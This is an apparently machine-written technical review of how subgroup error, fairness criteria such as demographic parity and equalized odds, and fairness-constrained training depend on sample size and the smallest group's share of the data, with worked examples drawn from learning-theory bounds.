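# How subgroup accuracy and fairness change with the amount of training data

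## What do group accuracy, fairness criteria and sample complexity mean?

Subgroup accuracy is a model's accuracy on one part of the population it serves, such as patients of one ethnicity or loan applicants of one sex. A model can be accurate overall but inaccurate for a small group, and the amount and mix of its training data strongly affect whether this happens. Research on the subject draws on statistical learning theory, which studies how many examples a learning method needs before its accuracy on new cases is predictable, and on algorithmic fairness, which compares a model's decisions and mistakes across groups.

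The usual setting is classification. Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning*, introduce it with an example in which a developer has a sample of medical images, each labelled by whether it shows a certain abnormality, and wants a rule that labels new images correctly. The developer fixes a class of candidate rules, such as all neural networks of a given design, and searches it for a good one. A *loss* scores each prediction, most simply with 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer. The model's *risk* is its expected loss over the whole population. The developer cannot compute the risk directly, because it depends on people outside the sample, so the standard substitute is *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM), choosing the candidate with the lowest average loss on the training examples.

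### Averages over groups

A *group risk* is a model's expected loss on people from one group, or *group error* when the loss counts mistakes. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, distinguish a group's *prevalence*, its share of the population, from its *allocation*, its share of the training set. The two can differ widely: a minority may make up 5% of a hospital's patients and 1% of the records in a research dataset. The risk over the whole population is the average of the group risks, weighted by prevalence:

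population risk = (prevalence of A × risk on A) + (prevalence of B × risk on B) + …

Suppose 95% of people belong to the majority and 5% to the minority, and the model errs on 5% of each. If the minority's error rises by ten points, to 15%, the overall error rises by only half a point, to 0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 15% = 5.5%. Minimising the average therefore does little to prevent such a rise. The average even falls if the majority's error drops by slightly more than half a point in exchange. In training, the weights come from allocation, so if the minority makes up 1% of the examples, the same ten-point rise adds only a tenth of a point to the training average.

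Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan warn in the introduction to their textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* that a "5% error" statistic can hide terrible performance for a minority. If the majority makes up 95% of the population and the minority 5%, a model that is right about everyone in the majority and wrong about everyone in the minority has an overall error of 5%.

*Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) proves that if a model has the lowest population risk in its class, any other model in the class with different group risks must be worse for at least one group. If the other model were better for some groups and worse for none, its population risk, which is a weighted average of the group risks, would be below the minimum. So no remedy that stays within the class can improve on the true minimiser for one group without harming another. A model trained on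 a finite sample is generally not the true minimiser, so it may be possible to improve it for every group at once.

### Sample size

*Excess risk* is how much a learned model's risk exceeds that of the best model in some comparison set. When the comparison is with the best single rule for everyone, excess risk can shrink to zero while one group's error stays high, because that rule may be inaccurate for that group.

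The way averages behave determines how fast the shortfall shrinks. A fixed model with a true error of 10% will make about 10 mistakes on 100 records, give or take 3, and about 1,000 mistakes on 10,000 records, give or take 30. With a hundred times as many records, the swing in the count is only ten times as large, so the measured error rate is off by about 3 percentage points with 100 records and 0.3 with 10,000. In general, the uncertainty falls as one over the square root of the number of records, and for a group's error rate, only the group's own records count.

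ERM compares many candidate rules, and some will fit the sample well by luck. The richer the class of rules, the more likely this is. *VC dimension* measures this richness. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, 2023) defines it using the 2^m ways to attach yes-or-no labels to m cases. A class shatters those cases if it contains a rule for every one of the 2^m labellings, and its VC dimension is the size of the largest set it can shatter. Rules of the form "approve if the credit score exceeds some cut-off" have a VC dimension of 1. The cut-off can fall on either side of a single applicant's score, but with two applicants no cut-off approves the lower score and rejects the higher. Straight-line boundaries over two features have a VC dimension of 3.

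*Sample complexity* is the number of examples needed to bring the excess risk below a tolerance ε with probability at least 1 − δ, for any population. For ERM over a class of VC dimension d, it grows in proportion to (d + log(1/δ))/ε², so halving the tolerance takes four times the data. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Agnostic PAC Learning for Partial Concept Classes* (Zou, 2026) restates this classical result. No other method can improve on that order of growth in general.

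The formula leaves out the constant, so it shows how the required sample scales but not how many records are needed. Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy (2026) proved the sharpest bound of this kind for a different learning method in *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm*, and the constant in their theorem was 200 million. Their result does settle how the rate depends on the difficulty of the task. Excess risk shrinks as one over the sample size if the best rule in the class makes no mistakes, but only as one over the square root of the sample size if even that rule makes appreciable mistakes. A group whose outcomes are hard to predict can therefore need many more examples than a group whose outcomes are easy to predict. Sterkenburg cautions that the whole theory seems unable to explain why deep neural networks do so well on new data.

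All these guarantees concern the average over the population. Suppose a model's population risk is within one point of the best rule's, and the majority does exactly as well as it would under that rule. A minority that makes up 5% of the population could then do up to 20 points worse than it would under that rule. A fairness constraint adds its own sample requirement, because it must also hold for people outside the sample.

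The same square root applies to testing a model. Suppose 500 of 10,000 test records come from the minority, and the model errs on 10% of each group. The 95% margin is roughly 1.96 × √(error × (1 − error) / records), which is 2.6 points for the minority and 0.6 points for the majority. The minority's true error could plausibly lie between 7.4% and 12.6%, so an auditor could not tell a two-point gap from no gap. Matching the majority's margin would take 9,500 minority records, or about 190,000 records drawn at random from the population. These margins are for one fixed model, and retraining it on a fresh sample would change the minority's error again.

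Real audits can involve far smaller groups. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), an evaluation of fairness adjustments to vendor-controlled early warning systems, reports results for an unknown-gender category with 42 test records. Four mistakes in 42 records would be an error of 9.5%, with a 95% interval from about 4% to 22%. That interval comes from the Wilson formula, which handles small samples better than the simple margin above. The subgroup evaluation toolbox *meval* (2025) applies the same formula to accuracy and similar metrics. Another common method, the bootstrap, recomputes a metric on many resamples of the test data, but *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) warns that it becomes unreliable when samples are extremely small. Combining several attributes, such as age, sex and ethnicity, quickly produces samples of that size.

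### Fairness criteria

*Demographic parity* requires the same rate of positive predictions in every group, such as the same share of loans approved. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proposed *equalized odds*, which also takes the true outcomes into account. It requires equal true positive rates (the share of people with a positive outcome whom the model marks positive) and equal false positive rates (the share of people with a negative outcome whom the model marks positive). *Worst-group error* is the highest error among the groups considered. The goal is to reduce it, which can happen without the groups becoming equal.

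The criteria can conflict sharply. For example, a lender might have 1,000 applicants in group A, of whom 500 would repay, and 1,000 in group B, of whom 200 would repay.

| Lending rule | Approved, A / B | True positive rate, A / B | False positive rate, A / B | Error, A / B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect prediction | 50% / 20% | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Approve everyone | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 50% / 80% |
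| Approve half of each group, imperfectly | 50% / 50% | 80% / 80% | 20% / 42.5% | 20% / 38% |

Perfect prediction violates demographic parity. Approving everyone satisfies both demographic parity and equalized odds, but has a worst-group error of 80%. Approving half of each group satisfies demographic parity, but it means lending to many people in B who will default. Hardt and colleagues object to demographic parity for this reason, since a lender can satisfy it by approving qualified applicants in one group and unqualified ones in another. They note that this can happen without ill will when there is little or no training data from a group.

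Equalized odds has also been criticized. The chapter *Classification* of the same textbook explains that when positive outcomes are more common in one group than in another, the most accurate predictor will generally have unequal error rates, and forcing them to be equal makes predictions worse for some group than they could be. Defenders of the criterion answer that unequal error rates still show who is harmed by mistakes, and that measuring them gives decision makers an incentive to collect better data.

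How a fairness criterion divides the records determines the sample size behind each rate. Demographic parity uses all of a group's records, while equalized odds splits them by outcome into cells that can be much smaller than the group. If 10% of the 500 minority records in the earlier example have a positive outcome, the true positive rate is estimated from 50 people, and a measured rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. Hardt and colleagues set this problem aside by assuming that group and outcome are "reasonably well balanced".

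Even large datasets often include too few people from a small group to measure its error rates precisely. In *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) predicted deaths in intensive care from the clinical notes of 25,879 patients. Only 3.4% of the patients, about 880 people, were Hispanic, and 10.3% of them, about 90, died. Chen and colleagues tested on a quarter of the data, so a false negative rate for Hispanic patients would be based on about 23 deaths.

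Their US census income data show the effect on margins of error. A model that predicted whether someone earned over $50,000 a year missed 38.8% (±2.6 points) of high-earning men and 44.8% (±6.4 points) of high-earning women. Among low earners, the margin was narrower for women (±0.8 points) than for men (±1.1 points). The data include enough women to study as a group, but few of them are high earners.

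### Causes of a gap

Chen and colleagues split each group's expected error into variance, bias and noise. The gap between two groups is then the size of the sum of three differences:

gap = |(noise A − noise B) + (bias A − bias B) + (variance A − variance B)|

Variance is the error that comes from which examples happened to be in the training set. It results from having too few examples, and more records from the affected group should reduce it. Bias, in this technical sense, is the error of the typical model, averaged over possible training sets, relative to the best possible prediction. A large difference in bias between groups means that the class of models is not flexible enough to fit both groups well.

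Barocas and his co-authors give an example of such a misfit. Some websites have treated unusual names as a sign of a fake account. An unusual name is mild evidence of a fake in a culture where most people share a small set of names, but where most names are unique, a very common name is more suspicious. A model with a single weight on how common a name is cannot be right for both cultures, however many names it is trained on. A more flexible model can, but flexibility raises the VC dimension and therefore the number of examples needed, so fixing the misfit can mean that there are again too few examples.

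A group's accuracy can also be low because the objective gives the group too little weight. This is easy to confuse with having too little data, because a small group usually has both problems. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) uses one number for the weight a planner puts on a group's error and another for the amount of data available about the group, and a planner can collect extra data on a group without giving it extra weight.

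A small example shows how weight and misfit together affect each group's error. Suppose an outcome equals a feature x in the majority and −x in the minority, where x has mean 0 and variance 1 in both groups, and one line through the origin is fitted to everyone by least squares. With weights of 95% and 5%, the best slope is 0.9, and the squared error is 0.01 for the majority and 3.61 for the minority, even with unlimited data. Equal weights give a slope of zero and an error of 1 for each group. Separate lines give zero error for both. Reweighting moved error from one group to the other, and only the more flexible model removed it. If one line had been right for both groups, the weights would have made no difference with unlimited data. *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?* (2022) contains a more general analysis of linear regression, in which the minority's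 error includes a term for this misfit. In the large-sample limit, only that term depends on the majority's share.

Noise is the error that remains when a model makes the best possible prediction from the available features. More examples do not remove it, though measuring more variables might. In the income data, Chen and colleagues used a nearest-neighbour method to estimate that the lowest achievable error was between 10% and 19% for men and between 4% and 7% for women, so at least part of the higher error they found for men was probably noise. Larger groups do not always get more accurate predictions. In the intensive care data, white patients were 70.8% of the total, but predictions were most accurate for the much smaller group of Hispanic patients.

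Developers can estimate variance by retraining on resampled data, but noise and bias are hard to estimate separately when there are many features. Without assumptions about the population, no estimate of noise is guaranteed to converge to the true value. Comparing two models on the same group avoids part of this difficulty, because the noise is the same for both and cancels out.

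## How many examples does training under a fairness constraint need?

A fairness constraint limits how far a model's rates may differ between groups. The number of examples required depends on whether the developer uses them only to check a finished classifier or also to choose one.

### Checking a fixed classifier

No sample can show that a classifier satisfies equalized odds exactly, and in small samples the groups' measured rates often cannot even match. If two people in one group and three in the other have a positive outcome, the measured true positive rate can be 0, 1/2 or 1 in the first group and 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1 in the second. These rates are equal only if the classifier labels all five people positive or none of them.

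Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017) therefore use an approximate criterion in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*. They define a classifier's gap as the larger of two differences between the groups, one in true positive rates and the other in false positive rates. Each rate is measured within one cell of group and outcome, such as minority applicants who would repay. This protects small groups, because if the criterion compared shares of the whole population instead, a cell containing 1% of people could add at most one percentage point to the gap, however badly the classifier treated them.

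Their test for a gap of size α computes the gap on the sample and raises an alarm if it exceeds α/2. With probability at least 1 − δ, the test clears a classifier that has no gap and flags one whose gap is α or more, provided that

n > 16 log(32/δ) / (α² × P)

where n is the number of examples, P is the probability of the smallest cell and the logarithm is natural. A classifier with a true gap between zero and α may get either answer.

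For a gap of 10 points, a 5% chance of error and a smallest cell that holds 5% of the population, the formula gives about 207,000 examples, of which about 10,300 fall in the smallest cell. An ordinary power calculation gives a far smaller number. To detect a difference between rates of about 50% and 60% with the conventional 5% significance level and 80% power, an auditor needs about 390 people in each of the two cells, or about 8,000 examples in total if each cell holds 5% of the population. Raising the power to 95%, which is closer to what the theorem guarantees, increases the total to about 13,000.

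The difference arises because the proof is cautious at each step. It requires every measured rate to be within α/4 of the true rate, allows for a cell with only half the expected number of people, and assumes the worst case for the variability of each rate. The formula is therefore a poor guide to the size of an audit, but it scales in the same way as the power calculation. In both, halving the gap to be detected quadruples the sample, and halving the share of the smallest cell doubles it.

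If the auditor could use targeted sampling to fill all four cells equally, P would rise from 5% to 25% and the formula would give about 41,000 examples instead of 207,000. In practice, an auditor can usually choose people by group but not by outcome, because nobody knows until later who will repay a loan.

In *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026), the requirement takes the form of a minimum number of records for each group. The authors consider a company that replaces its model during an audit. The auditor has labelled records from the old model and a set of possible replacements, and must estimate the old model's demographic parity gap and find a replacement with nearly the same gap. When the set of replacements is finite, the proof bounds the chance of misjudging any one of them by a quantity that shrinks exponentially in

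m₀ × m₁ / (m₀ + m₁)

where m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of records from the two groups. With 500 records from each group this expression equals 250. With 500 from the minority and 9,500 from the majority it equals 475, and no number of majority records can raise it above 500. An auditor with plenty of majority records can therefore improve the estimate only by finding more people from the minority.

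This task is harder than testing one classifier because the auditor also searches through the replacements, so the required sample grows with the logarithm of the number of replacements. Ajarra and Basu state in one place that such an audit takes more data than learning a model, and in another that it is less complex than learning, so their paper does not settle which needs more data. Their experimental results are also hard to interpret, because the error in the estimated gap is below half a percentage point in the text, but a table lists errors of 2.3 points on criminal justice records and 0.8 points on student records, each with 1,000 labelled examples.

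### Constrained training

The simplest way to learn a fair classifier is to add the constraint to ERM. The developer searches a class of rules for the one that solves this problem:

minimise the average training loss
subject to: training gap ≤ τ

Here the training gap is the gap measured on the training examples, and τ is a tolerance the developer chooses. The same form covers other criteria. The overview *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) extends it to numerical predictions and numerical attributes, such as age, by dividing them into ranges. Each further division leaves fewer records in each cell.

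A rule that meets the constraint on the training set can violate it in the population, because training selects rules with a small measured gap, and a gap can be small by luck. Suppose a rule has a true positive rate of 80% for the majority and 65% for the minority, and the training set has 50 minority members with a positive outcome. There is about a 1.6% chance that the rule classifies at least 40 of the 50 correctly and so shows no shortfall. If training chooses among 100 such rules whose mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one shows no shortfall is about 80%.

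The problem is more extreme for very flexible models, which can label every training example correctly. Such a model has a true positive rate of 100% and a false positive rate of zero in both groups, so its training gap is zero. The constraint then has no effect on training, although the model may make many more mistakes on new people from the minority than from the majority.

Woodworth and colleagues bound both problems for a class of VC dimension d. With high probability, and up to constant factors, constrained training gives

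excess error ≤ √((d + log(1/δ)) / n)
population gap ≤ τ + √((d + log(1/δ)) / (n × P))

The excess error is measured against the best rule in the class with zero gap. It depends on the total number of examples, while the gap depends on the number in the smallest cell. The main text leaves P out of the second bound, but the appendix includes it and the proof requires it, because only people in a cell provide information about that cell's rate.

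Woodworth and colleagues construct a case where constrained training fails, since an upper bound alone does not show that it has this weakness. One rule in the class errs at the same low rate in every cell. All the other rules are perfect except in one small cell, where each errs at a rate of α. The first rule is therefore fair, while the others have a gap of α.

On a finite sample, the fair rule will probably make a mistake somewhere. If the class is large, at least one of the unfair rules will probably make none, because the sample contains few people from the small cell. A rule with no training mistakes also has no training gap, so constrained ERM accepts it and prefers it to the fair rule. With probability at least one half, the chosen rule then has a population gap of at least

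3 log((number of rules − 1) / 5) / (4 × n × P)

If the sample is large enough to contain 50 people from the small cell on average, this is about 8 points for a class of 1,000 rules and 18 points for a class of a million. With 500 people from the cell, the second figure falls to 1.8 points. (The appendix proves the same result in different notation, with m for the number of examples and n for the number of rules.)

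The lower bound implies that the gap left by constrained training can grow with the size of the class. This bound falls in proportion to 1/(n × P), while the upper bound falls more slowly, in proportion to 1/√(n × P), so the true worst case for constrained training could lie anywhere between the two.

### Correcting the model on fresh data

Woodworth and colleagues split the training data in half so that the fairness guarantee doesn't depend on the richness of the hypothesis class. They train a model on the first half using empirical risk minimization under a fairness constraint. They then freeze the model and use the second half to correct its decisions with a version of Hardt and colleagues' post-processing method.

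The correction ignores everything about a person except the model's prediction and the person's group. It consists of four probabilities, one for each combination of the two, and each is the chance of a positive decision. Suppose half of each group would repay a loan. The model has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20% for the majority, and 70% and 25% for the minority. The lender can equalise the rates by approving 85% of the majority applicants whom the model marks positive and 10% of those it marks negative, while following the model for the minority:

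majority true positive rate = 0.85 × 80% + 0.10 × 20% = 70%
majority false positive rate = 0.85 × 20% + 0.10 × 80% = 25%

Both groups now have an error of 27.5%. The minority's error has not fallen, and the majority's has risen from 20%. No other correction that uses only these predictions would equalise the rates at a lower error.

For two groups, every such correction is a random mixture of 16 fixed rules, because there are 16 ways to assign a yes or a no to the four combinations of group and original prediction. This number does not depend on how complex the original model is. The frozen model was not trained on the second half of the data, so the rates measured on that half are unbiased estimates. Finding the correction is therefore almost as easy as testing a fixed classifier.

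Up to constant factors, the full procedure guarantees that

excess error ≤ √((d + log(1/δ)) / (n × P))
population gap ≤ √(log(1/δ) / (n × P))

To bring the excess error down to ε and the fairness gap down to α, a developer needs on the order of (d/ε² + 1/α²)/P examples, where d is the VC dimension and P is the smallest cell's share of the data. If d is 100, ε and α are both 10 percentage points, and P is 5%, the accuracy part comes to 200,000 examples and the fairness part to 2,000, ignoring constants. The upper bound for constrained training alone also multiplies the fairness part by d, which would raise that part to 200,000. Without that factor, the fairness part is of the same order as the number of examples needed to detect a gap of size α.

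The correction can reduce accuracy, and its accuracy bound contains P, whereas the bound for constrained training alone did not. Woodworth and colleagues prove that removing a gap raises the overall error by at most the size of that gap. The gap that remains after the first step is of order √(d/(n × P)), which is larger for a richer class, and the second step can add that much to the error.

Correction alone would be simpler, but it can fail badly. In one of the paper's examples, group membership predicts the outcome with 95% accuracy, and another feature predicts it with 90% accuracy and equal error rates in both groups. Unconstrained training produces a model that predicts from group membership alone. The correction uses only the prediction and the group, which now carry the same information, so it can equalise the error rates only by ignoring both and doing no better than a coin flip.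 Training under the constraint would lead the developer towards the other feature, which gives a fair rule with an error of 10%.

The guarantee compares the result with the best gap-free rule in the class, and in some classes the only such rule gives everyone the same decision. It does not cover how much accuracy is lost by imposing the constraint itself. The correction also requires knowing each person's group at the time of the decision, but the law may forbid this or the records may not include it. A lender can, however, update the correction as new outcomes arrive without retraining the model.

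The main obstacle is computation, because the first step requires finding the rule with the fewest mistakes, which is intractable for almost any interesting class of rules. Woodworth and colleagues prove that the problem remains hard for linear models even with an easier loss, assuming that certain random logic problems are hard to solve. They suggest a weaker criterion, equalized correlations, which constrains only the correlations between prediction, group and outcome. This criterion is tractable for linear models, and it is equivalent to equalized odds for those models if all the variables are jointly normal. Otherwise, a model can satisfy it and still have unequal error rates.

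### Methods that developers can run

*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal et al., 2018) turns the constrained problem into a series of ordinary training runs. In each round, the algorithm increases the weight on the constraints that the latest model violates on the training data. It converts the weights into penalties for particular decisions and trains a new model with them. For demographic parity, the penalty for approving someone is the weight for their group divided by the group's share of the data, minus an amount common to everyone. The same weight therefore has a much larger effect per person in a group that makes up 5% of the data than in one that makes up 95%. The final classifier makes each decision with a model picked at random from all the rounds.

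Unlike post-processing, this method does not require a person's group at decision time. For most model classes, its excess error shrinks as one over the square root of the total number of examples. For demographic parity, the guaranteed bound on the difference between a group's approval rate and the overall rate shrinks as one over the square root of the number of examples from that group. For equalized odds, the bound for each combination of group and true outcome shrinks in the same way with the number of examples in that combination.

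Class complexity remains in the fairness guarantee, though less visibly. The theorem requires the developer to loosen the training constraint to allow for sampling error, by

C′ × (1/√(group size) + 1/√(total size))

where C′ increases with the complexity of the class. Without this slack, the constraint might exclude the best fair classifier, whose measured rates will differ a little by chance.

The theorem's guarantee is conservative. With 10,000 examples, 500 of them from the minority, and 95% confidence, the slack for demographic parity is about 20 points even if the complexity term is zero. With 1,000 positive outcomes, 50 of them in the minority, the slack for equalized odds is about 65 points. In their experiments, Agarwal and colleagues instead used tolerances between 0.1 and 10 points. On four datasets of roughly 8,000 to 60,000 people, most of the methods they compared greatly reduced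 or removed the disparity on test data with little loss of accuracy. Those results predate recent models, but they show that the method can do much better than its worst-case guarantee.

Donini, Oneto and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical Risk Minimization Under Fairness Constraints*, constrain only the loss on people with a positive outcome. If the loss counts mistakes, this amounts to equal true positive rates. Let B(m) be the largest difference between average and expected loss, over all models in the class, that m examples allow with high probability. Their theorem states that

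excess risk ≤ 2 × B(all examples)
population gap ≤ ε + 2 × [B(positives in group A) + B(positives in group B)]

where ε is the gap the developer is willing to accept. For linear models of bounded size, B(m) shrinks as 1/√m. With 5,000 positive examples from the majority and 50 from the minority, the minority contributes about 91% of the sum in brackets. Doubling the majority's positives would reduce the sum by less than 3%, while doubling the minority's would reduce it by about 27%.

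The exact constraint leads to a hard optimisation problem here too, so Donini and colleagues replace it with a simpler one that compares the model's average scores for people with positive outcomes in each group. For a linear model, the algorithm computes the difference between these groups' average feature values. With the strictest tolerance, it allows only models whose weights are perpendicular to that difference, so that both averages get the same score. If the minority average comes from 50 people, sampling error shifts it, and the constraint makes the weights perpendicular to a slightly wrong difference. Equal average scores also do not guarantee equal true positive rates, but Donini and colleagues give a condition that developers can check to see how closely one approximates the other.

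| Procedure | Excess error depends on | Population gap depends on | Class complexity in the fairness guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing a fixed classifier (Woodworth and colleagues) | not applicable | smallest cell | no |
| Constrained ERM alone (Woodworth and colleagues) | all examples | smallest cell | yes |
| Constrained ERM, then correction (Woodworth and colleagues) | smallest cell | smallest cell | no |
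| Reductions, demographic parity (Agarwal and colleagues) | all examples | each group's examples | yes |
| Reductions, equalized odds (Agarwal and colleagues) | all examples | examples in each cell | yes |
| Constraint on positive outcomes (Donini and colleagues) | all examples | each group's positive examples | yes |

Every procedure in the table is limited by the size of the smallest group. Methods that only constrain training can have an excess error that depends on the size of the whole dataset, but only because they leave a larger fairness gap in the population. Correcting that gap on fresh data makes the error depend on the smallest group instead. A developer with 100,000 records and 50 positive minority cases can therefore choose whether the shortage affects the error or the fairness gap, but cannot avoid both effects without more minority cases or stronger assumptions about the population.

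### Training fairness and test fairness

The bounds so far hold for the worst model in a class, so they cannot explain why two training methods for the same neural network differ in how well their fairness carries over to new people. Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, replace the complexity of the class with *mutual information*, a measure of how much the trained model reveals about the records it learned from. A model that would have come out the same with other records has low mutual information, however many parameters it has. For demographic parity and fixed group sizes n₀ and n₁, the simplest version of their bound on the average difference between the test gap and the training gap is

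√(n/2 × I) × (1/(n₀ + 2) + 1/(n₁ + 2))

where n is the total number of records and I is the mutual information. The outcomes play no direct part, because demographic parity compares only predictions. For a fixed total, the second factor is smallest when the groups are equal in size. With 1,000 records, it is about five times as large for a split of 950 and 50 as for a split of 500 and 500. For equalized odds, the size of the smallest cell takes the place of the group sizes.

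If the minority stays at 50 records and the majority grows from 50 to 950, the formula's bound rises by two thirds at the same mutual information. It rises because its proof assumes every record could have as much influence as a minority record, so the increase is not evidence that extra majority records make fairness less reliable. For a fixed model with approval rates near 50%, the extra records reduce the standard error of the measured gap from 10 points to about 7.

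Laakom and colleagues trained neural networks on COMPAS, a dataset about predicting reoffending, and on US census income data. On COMPAS, ERM and three methods that penalise unfairness during training all had larger gaps on test data than on training data, especially with few records. For some of the penalties, the difference between the test and training gaps was twice as large as for ERM. A penalty pushes the model to reduce the gap measured on the training data, and with few records the model can do so by fitting quirks of the sample.

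The authors then changed the training algorithm to draw half of every batch, the small set of records it uses for each update, from each group. The table gives the demographic parity gap on COMPAS test data, in percentage points, with gender as the protected attribute.

| Penalty | 250 records | 2,500 records | 250 records, balanced batches | 2,500 records, balanced batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
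| Difference in average predictions (DiffDP) | 5.6 | 2.6 | 4.2 | 0.3 |
| Statistical dependence on group (HSIC) | 10.1 | 9.8 | 5.9 | 0.8 |
| Prejudice Remover | 12.8 | 13.6 | 10.6 | 12.6 |

Balancing reduced the gap in every case, but the size of the reduction varied widely. With 2,500 records, it cut the gap about ninefold for DiffDP and twelvefold for HSIC, but by only 7% for Prejudice Remover. The paper calls the improvement "an order of magnitude", which is therefore too broad. With race as the attribute and 2,500 records, the gap fell from 1.7 to 0.5 points for DiffDP, from 5.5 to 1.6 for HSIC and from 15.1 to 14.2 for Prejudice Remover.

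It is less clear that balancing worked by reducing overfitting. A gap caused by overfitting should shrink with more data, but without balancing, the HSIC gap for gender hardly changed between 250 and 2,500 records. Balanced batches also use the smaller group's records more often without adding new people, so the group sizes in the theorem stay the same. They do change what the algorithm optimises, because each update gives the groups equal weight and compares them on equal numbers of records. That may account for much of the improvement. The table reports only the parity gap, so it doesn't show whether the balanced models were less accurate.

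Developers usually train a model several times with different penalties or tolerances and keep the best one, and each comparison can fit the final choice more closely to the same records. Zamani, Sadeghi and Skoglund (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Adaptive Learning Under Privacy and Fairness Constraints*, treat the whole sequence of models, evaluations and stopping decisions as one output. If there is a limit on how much new information about the data each step reveals, the sum of those limits bounds how much is revealed by whichever model the developer selects.

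For an average loss between 0 and 1, measured on 10,000 records, the general bound limits the expected difference between training and population loss to 1.7 points after one step that reveals 5 nats (about 7 bits), and to 5 points after ten such steps. Stopping early raises the limit unless the decision to stop is based only on results that the developer has already counted.

Some fairness methods limit how much a model reveals about the protected attribute of the people in its training data. Zamani and colleagues also note that this does not ensure that a small parity gap measured on those people will be small in the population. The measured gap also depends on the people's other features, and a model can depend closely on those features while revealing little about who belonged to which group. Their guarantee for the gap therefore limits what the model reveals about the features and the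 protected attribute together.

The same reasoning applies to data set aside for checking fairness. If a developer trains 20 models with different tolerances and picks the one with the smallest gap on a held-out sample, that sample no longer gives an unbiased estimate of the chosen model's gap. An unbiased estimate requires records that were not used to choose the model, including enough people in the smallest cell.

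## How much accuracy does a fairness constraint cost when data are limited?

A fairness constraint can reduce accuracy in two ways. Even with unlimited data, the most accurate classifier that satisfies the constraint may make more mistakes than the most accurate classifier overall. With limited data, the developer must also estimate that fair classifier, and the estimate will make further mistakes. Collecting more data reduces only the loss from estimation.

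### Separate thresholds for each group

Without a constraint, the most accurate rule approves everyone whose probability of a positive label is above 1/2. Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Minimax Optimal Fair Classification with Bounded Demographic Disparity*, study what should replace this rule when the difference between two groups' approval rates must stay within a limit. If the unconstrained rule would exceed the limit, the best rule moves the groups' thresholds in opposite directions:

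threshold for the group with the higher approval rate = 1/2 + t / (2 × its prevalence)
threshold for the other group = 1/2 − t / (2 × its prevalence)

Here t is the smallest number that brings the gap down to the limit. Tightening the limit by one more percentage point raises the overall error by about t percentage points. The smaller group's threshold moves further because a change in its approval rate affects fewer people and adds fewer mistakes to the total.

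For example, suppose applicants' chances of repaying a loan are spread evenly between 0% and 100% in group A and between 0% and 60% in group B. The unconstrained rule approves 50% of A and 17% of B. The table shows the best rule that gives both groups the same approval rate.

| | B is 50% of applicants | B is 5% of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold, A / B | 62.5% / 37.5% | 51.0% / 30.6% |
| Approval rate in both groups | 37.5% | 49.0% |
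| Rise in A's error | 1.6 points | 0.01 points |
| Rise in B's error | 2.6 points | 6.3 points |
| Rise in overall error | 2.1 points | 0.3 points |

When B is small, the overall error hardly changes, but B's error rises by more than six points. The additional mistakes are loans to members of B who default. B also receives almost three times as many approvals as before, so whether the group is worse off depends on how much a default harms the borrower.

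On real data, the loss of accuracy can be modest. When Zeng and colleagues tightened the fairness limit from 14 points to zero on the Adult dataset of US census records, accuracy fell from 80.8% to 79.1%. It fell faster as the limit became tighter. Moving the limit from 14 to 12 points lowered accuracy by 0.1 points, while moving it from 4 to 2 lowered accuracy by 0.3.

### The cost of estimating the rule

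A developer who knew every applicant's chance of repaying could compute these thresholds exactly. In practice, both the probabilities and the thresholds are estimates. Zeng and colleagues prove a *minimax* lower bound on the resulting loss, meaning that no method can do better on every population in the class they consider. Up to a constant, the bound is

n^(−β(γ + 1)/(2β + d)) + n^(−(γ + 1)/(2γ))

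where n is the number of training examples, d is the number of features and β measures how smoothly the label probability changes with the features. The number γ describes how rare borderline cases are: the share of people within a distance ε of their group's threshold is of order ε^γ.

The term containing β and d comes from estimating the label probabilities and also appears in classification without a fairness constraint. The second term comes from estimating the thresholds. A sample of n people determines approval rates to within about 1/√n. If few people are near a threshold, moving it barely changes the approval rate, so the estimated threshold can be off by about n^(−1/(2γ)). A threshold that is off by ε misclassifies a share of people of order ε^γ, and each misclassification adds about ε to the expected error, which gives the second term.

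The threshold term dominates only if γ is greater than 1 + d/(2β). With four features and β = 1, γ would have to exceed 3, so borderline cases would have to be very rare. If γ is 1, halving the label-probability term takes eight times as much data, while halving the threshold term takes twice as much. The constraint then lowers accuracy but does not slow the rate of learning. If the unconstrained rule already meets the limit, the threshold term disappears.

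Zeng and colleagues also give a method that achieves this rate, so the bound cannot be improved by more than a constant factor. The rate depends only on the total number of examples, and the group sizes appear only in the constant. It applies to a combined loss, which is the excess error plus t times the amount by which the gap exceeds the limit. With this loss, a classifier cannot look better by breaking the constraint, but it may still exceed the limit.

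A developer can estimate the thresholds for demographic parity without knowing any outcomes, because the criterion concerns only predictions. *Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints* (Charpentier, Denis and colleagues, 2026) uses this in a method that equalises, across groups, the share of numerical predictions below chosen cut-offs. The method trains a model on labelled records and then adjusts its predictions using N unlabelled ones. The expected violation of the constraint is, up to a constant, at most 1/√N + K²/N, where K is the number of values a prediction can take. This bound does not depend on the original model's accuracy, though the final error does. Ignoring the constant, 10,000 unlabelled records give a bound of 5 percentage points when predictions can take 20 values, and no useful bound when they can take 100.

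### Guaranteeing the fairness level

Hou and Zhang (2024), in *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification*, object that earlier methods meet the limit only as the sample grows. Their method keeps the gap within the limit with a chosen probability, such as 95%, for any large enough finite sample, and it assumes almost nothing about the population. It starts from any trained model and uses fresh data to shift the decision rule, as in the two-step procedure of the previous section. It chooses the smallest shift that brings the measured gap down to the limit minus a safety margin.

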